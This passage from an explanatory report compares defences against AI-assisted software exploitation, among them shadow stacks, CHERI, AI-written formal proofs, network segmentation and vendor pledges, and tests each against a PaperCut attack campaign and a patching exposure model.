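Some protections leave memory flaws in place but make them harder to exploit. When a program calls a function, it stores the address to return to, and an attacker who overwrites that address can choose what runs next. A shadow stack is a second copy of these addresses in protected memory. The processor compares the two copies before returning and stops the program if they differ. Control Flow Guard, a Windows feature, checks certain other jumps against a list of permitted destinations.

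Xiao and colleagues recommend both because each blocks a whole group of attack techniques. They are also relatively easy to adopt, since developers can often turn them on by recompiling a program, although shadow stacks need a fairly recent processor. But neither stops an attacker from changing a program's data. If a program stores whether the user is an administrator, overwriting that value may be enough to take control without diverting the program from its normal execution paths.

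CHERI, a processor design from the University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International, stops many attacks at an earlier step. An ordinary pointer is a number that gives a location in memory. A CHERI pointer also records where its area of memory begins and ends and what the program may do there. A hidden tag lets the processor reject forged pointers. If the program tries to write past the end of the area, the processor blocks the write. Developers can usually adapt existing C and C++ code to CHERI with far less work than rewriting it in Rust. However, CHERI pointers take up twice as much memory as ordinary ones. CHERI also requires a new kind of processor, so it can't protect a hospital scanner that is already in use.

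AI could weaken protections that work mainly by making exploitation laborious, although standard defences cut Mythos Preview's successes on ExploitGym by 71 percent. *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal*, a security researcher's blog post from April 2026, overstates this when it argues that AI agents make such protections useless because an agent can keep improving an exploit by itself. With enough attempts, an agent may find a way to locate data that a program has hidden at a random location, but repeating the same write outside the permitted area achieves nothing if a CHERI processor blocks it.

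Even when these protections work, the program usually crashes. A crash is much better than losing control of the computer, but repeated crashes can put a factory controller or a hospital system out of service.

### Proving that software is safe

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a specification, a precise statement of what the program must or must never do. A small program called a proof checker confirms every step. Until recently, this took too much expert work for most software. The best-known verified program, the seL4 operating-system kernel, needed 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025).

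In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argued that language models are well suited to this work because their mistakes do little harm. If a model writes nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model tries again.

In October 2026, Anthropic and the formal-verification company Theorem presented proofs that Claude wrote for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

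The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by feeding software huge numbers of unusual inputs. Each test uses a small program that passes an input to a library. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved, for 239 of these programs, that no input under 64 MB could cause a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs cover every input below that limit, while testing covers only the inputs tried. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years and had to fix some of them before it could complete the proofs.

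These proofs establish much less than the seL4 proof, which shows that the kernel does what its specification requires. A library that gave a private file to the wrong person without crashing could still pass. Comparing Claude's work directly with seL4's 20 person-years would therefore exaggerate the savings. The new proofs don't cover parts of a library that the tests never reach, or applications that use the library differently from the tests. The proofs are also for code compiled for RISC-V, a processor design that few PCs use, and running in a simplified model of Linux.

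Other teams have begun to overcome some of these limits. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) presents the first published proof of a complete Linux program of a common type on x86, the processor design in most PCs and servers.

*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) shows that AI can also prove properties unrelated to memory. Its agents verified parts of the code behind the messaging app Signal. One property they proved, forward secrecy, means that an attacker who steals someone's current keys can't use them to read earlier messages. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, but people still have to trust about 26,000 lines that define what Signal should guarantee and how the processor works.

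Deciding what to prove may now be harder than proving it. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue this in *The proof is in the spec*, written for Runtime Verification, a company that sells such expertise. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is optimistic about the field but takes little confidence from the label "formally verified", because people use it for very different guarantees. If nobody thinks to specify that users must log in before changing a server's settings, a correct proof won't reveal that the login check is missing.

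Unverified software underneath a verified program is another risk. The blog kirancodes.me describes a test of a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library. The verified code had no memory errors in 105 million runs, according to a passage quoted in jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026). The test found two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered. One was a buffer overflow in the supporting software that the program needs to run, where the proofs would not have stopped an attacker.

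### Limiting what attackers can reach

Organisations can use some preventive measures without changing any software. If only employees use a program, an administrator can take it off the internet, often within hours. This protects against flaws nobody knows about, because outside attackers can't send the program anything. It also works for old equipment that doesn't need to be reachable from outside.

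Employees who work from home may then need a virtual private network (VPN) to log in to the company's network. But VPNs and firewalls have flaws too. Attackers have used a zero-day in the management interface of Palo Alto Networks firewalls, according to Security Intelligence's *Zero-day exploits underscore rising risks for internet-facing interfaces*. Glen Kendell, a technology executive quoted by Zero Day Clock, warns that these devices "may now be your greatest risk".

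An invented example shows why a VPN can still be worthwhile. Suppose a company has 20 programs on the internet, and each has an independent 2 percent chance of letting an attacker in during a year. The chance that at least one lets an attacker in is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33 percent. If the company puts them all behind a VPN with a 10 percent chance of letting an attacker in, the risk falls by more than two-thirds. But an attacker who gets through the VPN may be able to reach all 20 programs, so the company still has to protect them from one another.

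Segmentation divides a network into parts and allows only necessary connections between them. Least privilege means giving each program and user only the access they need. A related approach, Zero Trust, checks every request, even from inside the network. John Kindervag, who came up with the idea, argues that attackers exploit the trust companies build into their networks.

These measures take longer than unplugging a service, because staff must first find out which connections each system needs. Blocking the wrong one could stop a scanner from sending images to a doctor. Most of the evidence for segmentation comes from individual attacks, so it is hard to say how much segmentation reduces losses on average. In Faghani's simulation, faster patching did more than weaker connections between systems, but its rates did not come from real companies.

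Some of the strongest support for these defences comes from companies that sell them. Zscaler, for example, argues that businesses that can't "out-patch" AI must "out-architect" it, and recommends Zero Trust and decoys. The advice may be good, but independent evidence is a better basis for deciding how much to spend.

### What would have stopped the PaperCut attack?

The PaperCut campaign is a useful test because it was fast, used AI and succeeded against hundreds of organisations. One flaw was a missing login check, and the other let an attacker make the program load unsafe code. PaperCut was already written in a memory-safe language, Java.

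| Measure | Likely effect on the attack |
|---|---|
| Memory-safe language | None, because neither flaw was a memory error |
| Shadow stacks or CHERI | None, for the same reason |
| Proof that the program cannot crash or corrupt memory | None, because the attack required neither |
| Proof that only administrators can change settings | Could have stopped it, if someone had specified the requirement and proved it for the whole server |
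| Taking the server off the internet | Would have stopped attacks from outside |
| Filtering requests | Stopped at least one attack |
| Running PaperCut with few privileges | Would not have stopped the break-in, but could have limited the damage |
| Rebuilding the server | Would have removed the intruder, but not the flaw or the risk from stolen passwords |
| Patching within three days | Would have stopped this campaign, but perhaps not earlier attacks |

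Old, fairly simple measures would have helped against both the zero-day attacks before the patch and the later campaign, but the measures with the most impressive technical results would not have.

Limiting privileges would have helped most after the break-in. Some of the 12 organisations that lost control of a whole Windows network had given PaperCut administrator rights over it, which made the attacker's work much easier. Others had old, unpatched flaws elsewhere, so patching also helps to contain an attacker.

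Rebuilding servers every few hours would often have been too slow to stop the attacker, who took over each of the 12 networks in 5 to 144 minutes. Stolen passwords would also have kept working until someone changed them.

The ranking for PaperCut would be different for another attack. Shehada and Qian's Android exploits used flaws in the Linux kernel, which is mostly C code, so memory-safe code or CHERI could have blocked many attacks of that kind. Taking a service off the internet would not help much against a malicious app that is already installed. Organisations therefore need several kinds of prevention, and the right mix depends on what they run.

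### Getting prevention into use

Preventive changes have to reach users too. A program rewritten in Rust arrives as an update, so a router that never gets updates will not get the safer version either. But while a patch fixes flaws people have already found, a single preventive change can also block many that nobody has found yet.

Most customers can't make these changes themselves, because they don't control the vendor's code. In May 2024, CISA asked software makers to sign a voluntary "Secure by Design" pledge with seven security goals. CISA says the number of signatories grew from 68 to more than 250. Resilient Cyber counts more than 280, but found that only about 21 of them (7.5 percent) had published any update on their progress. Three-quarters of those updates came from security companies. Companies may improve their products without reporting it, but so few updates give little evidence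 that a voluntary pledge changes much.

Zero Day Clock calls on governments to make vendors legally liable for insecure products. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act already moves some responsibility onto manufacturers. A speaker quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Patch Responsibility Remains Up for Grabs as AI Unearths Decades of Flaws* welcomes this but cautions that regulation "won't replace sound architecture and resilient operations".

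Vendors can also turn protections on by default, so customers don't have to do anything. When Google Cloud did this, 99.5 percent of customers left them on, according to Zero Day Clock, even though some of the changes broke existing systems. This suggests that customers will accept some inconvenience for better security, although some may never have looked at the settings.

AI could lower the cost of writing safer code and proving it correct. Strange Attractor's *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* identifies three barriers to verification: missing tools, high costs and the possibility that nobody adopts the verified code. Of these, AI has most clearly reduced the costs. It has less effect on whether a hospital replaces a working device or a vendor supports an old one.

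### Comparing prevention with faster patching

| Strategy | Time to take effect | Systems it can protect | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster patching | Hours to months for each flaw | Systems that still get updates | Zero-days |
| Memory-safe languages | Years for a large product | New or rewritten software | Logic errors and old code |
| Shadow stacks | Next software build, on suitable hardware | Recompiled programs | Attacks that change only data |
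| CHERI | Years, because it needs new processors | Adapted programs on those processors | Logic errors |
| Formal verification | Depends on the specification and size of the program | Software with a suitable specification | Anything outside the proof |
| Taking services off the internet | Hours to days | Services that outsiders do not need | Attacks from inside, or through the VPN |
| Segmentation and least privilege | Weeks to years | Most networks, including old devices | The first system the attacker enters |

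The table uses the exposure formula to compare prevention with faster patching. It shows the average days of exposure per original flaw if prevention removes half of the flaws attackers would otherwise exploit, or if an organisation instead halves its patching half-life. A prevented flaw counts as zero days. The slow and quick fleets are the earlier examples, with half-lives of 43 days and 2.1 days.

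| Fleet and exploit date | No change | Patching half-life halved | Half of flaws prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, exploit on day 5 | 57.2 | 26.4 | 28.6 |
| Slow, exploit 7 days before patch | 69.0 | 38.0 | 34.5 |
| Quick, exploit on day 5 | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.3 |
| Quick, exploit 7 days before patch | 10.0 | 8.5 | 5.0 |

Faster patching and prevention help the slow fleet by similar amounts. The quick fleet gains more from faster patching when the exploit comes after the patch, but in that case it has little exposure left to remove. Against a zero-day, most of its exposure comes before the patch exists, so halving its patching time cuts exposure by only 15 percent, while prevention cuts it by half. Organisations that already patch quickly therefore have the most to gain from putting their next effort into prevention.

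The comparison leaves out how long each improvement takes. A slow organisation may be able to halve its patching time within a year by turning on automatic updates. It can't remove half of the flaws in its software that quickly. Android's large fall in memory-safety flaws took about five years. Neither improvement helps a hospital scanner that no longer gets updates, but the hospital could disconnect it from the internet this week.
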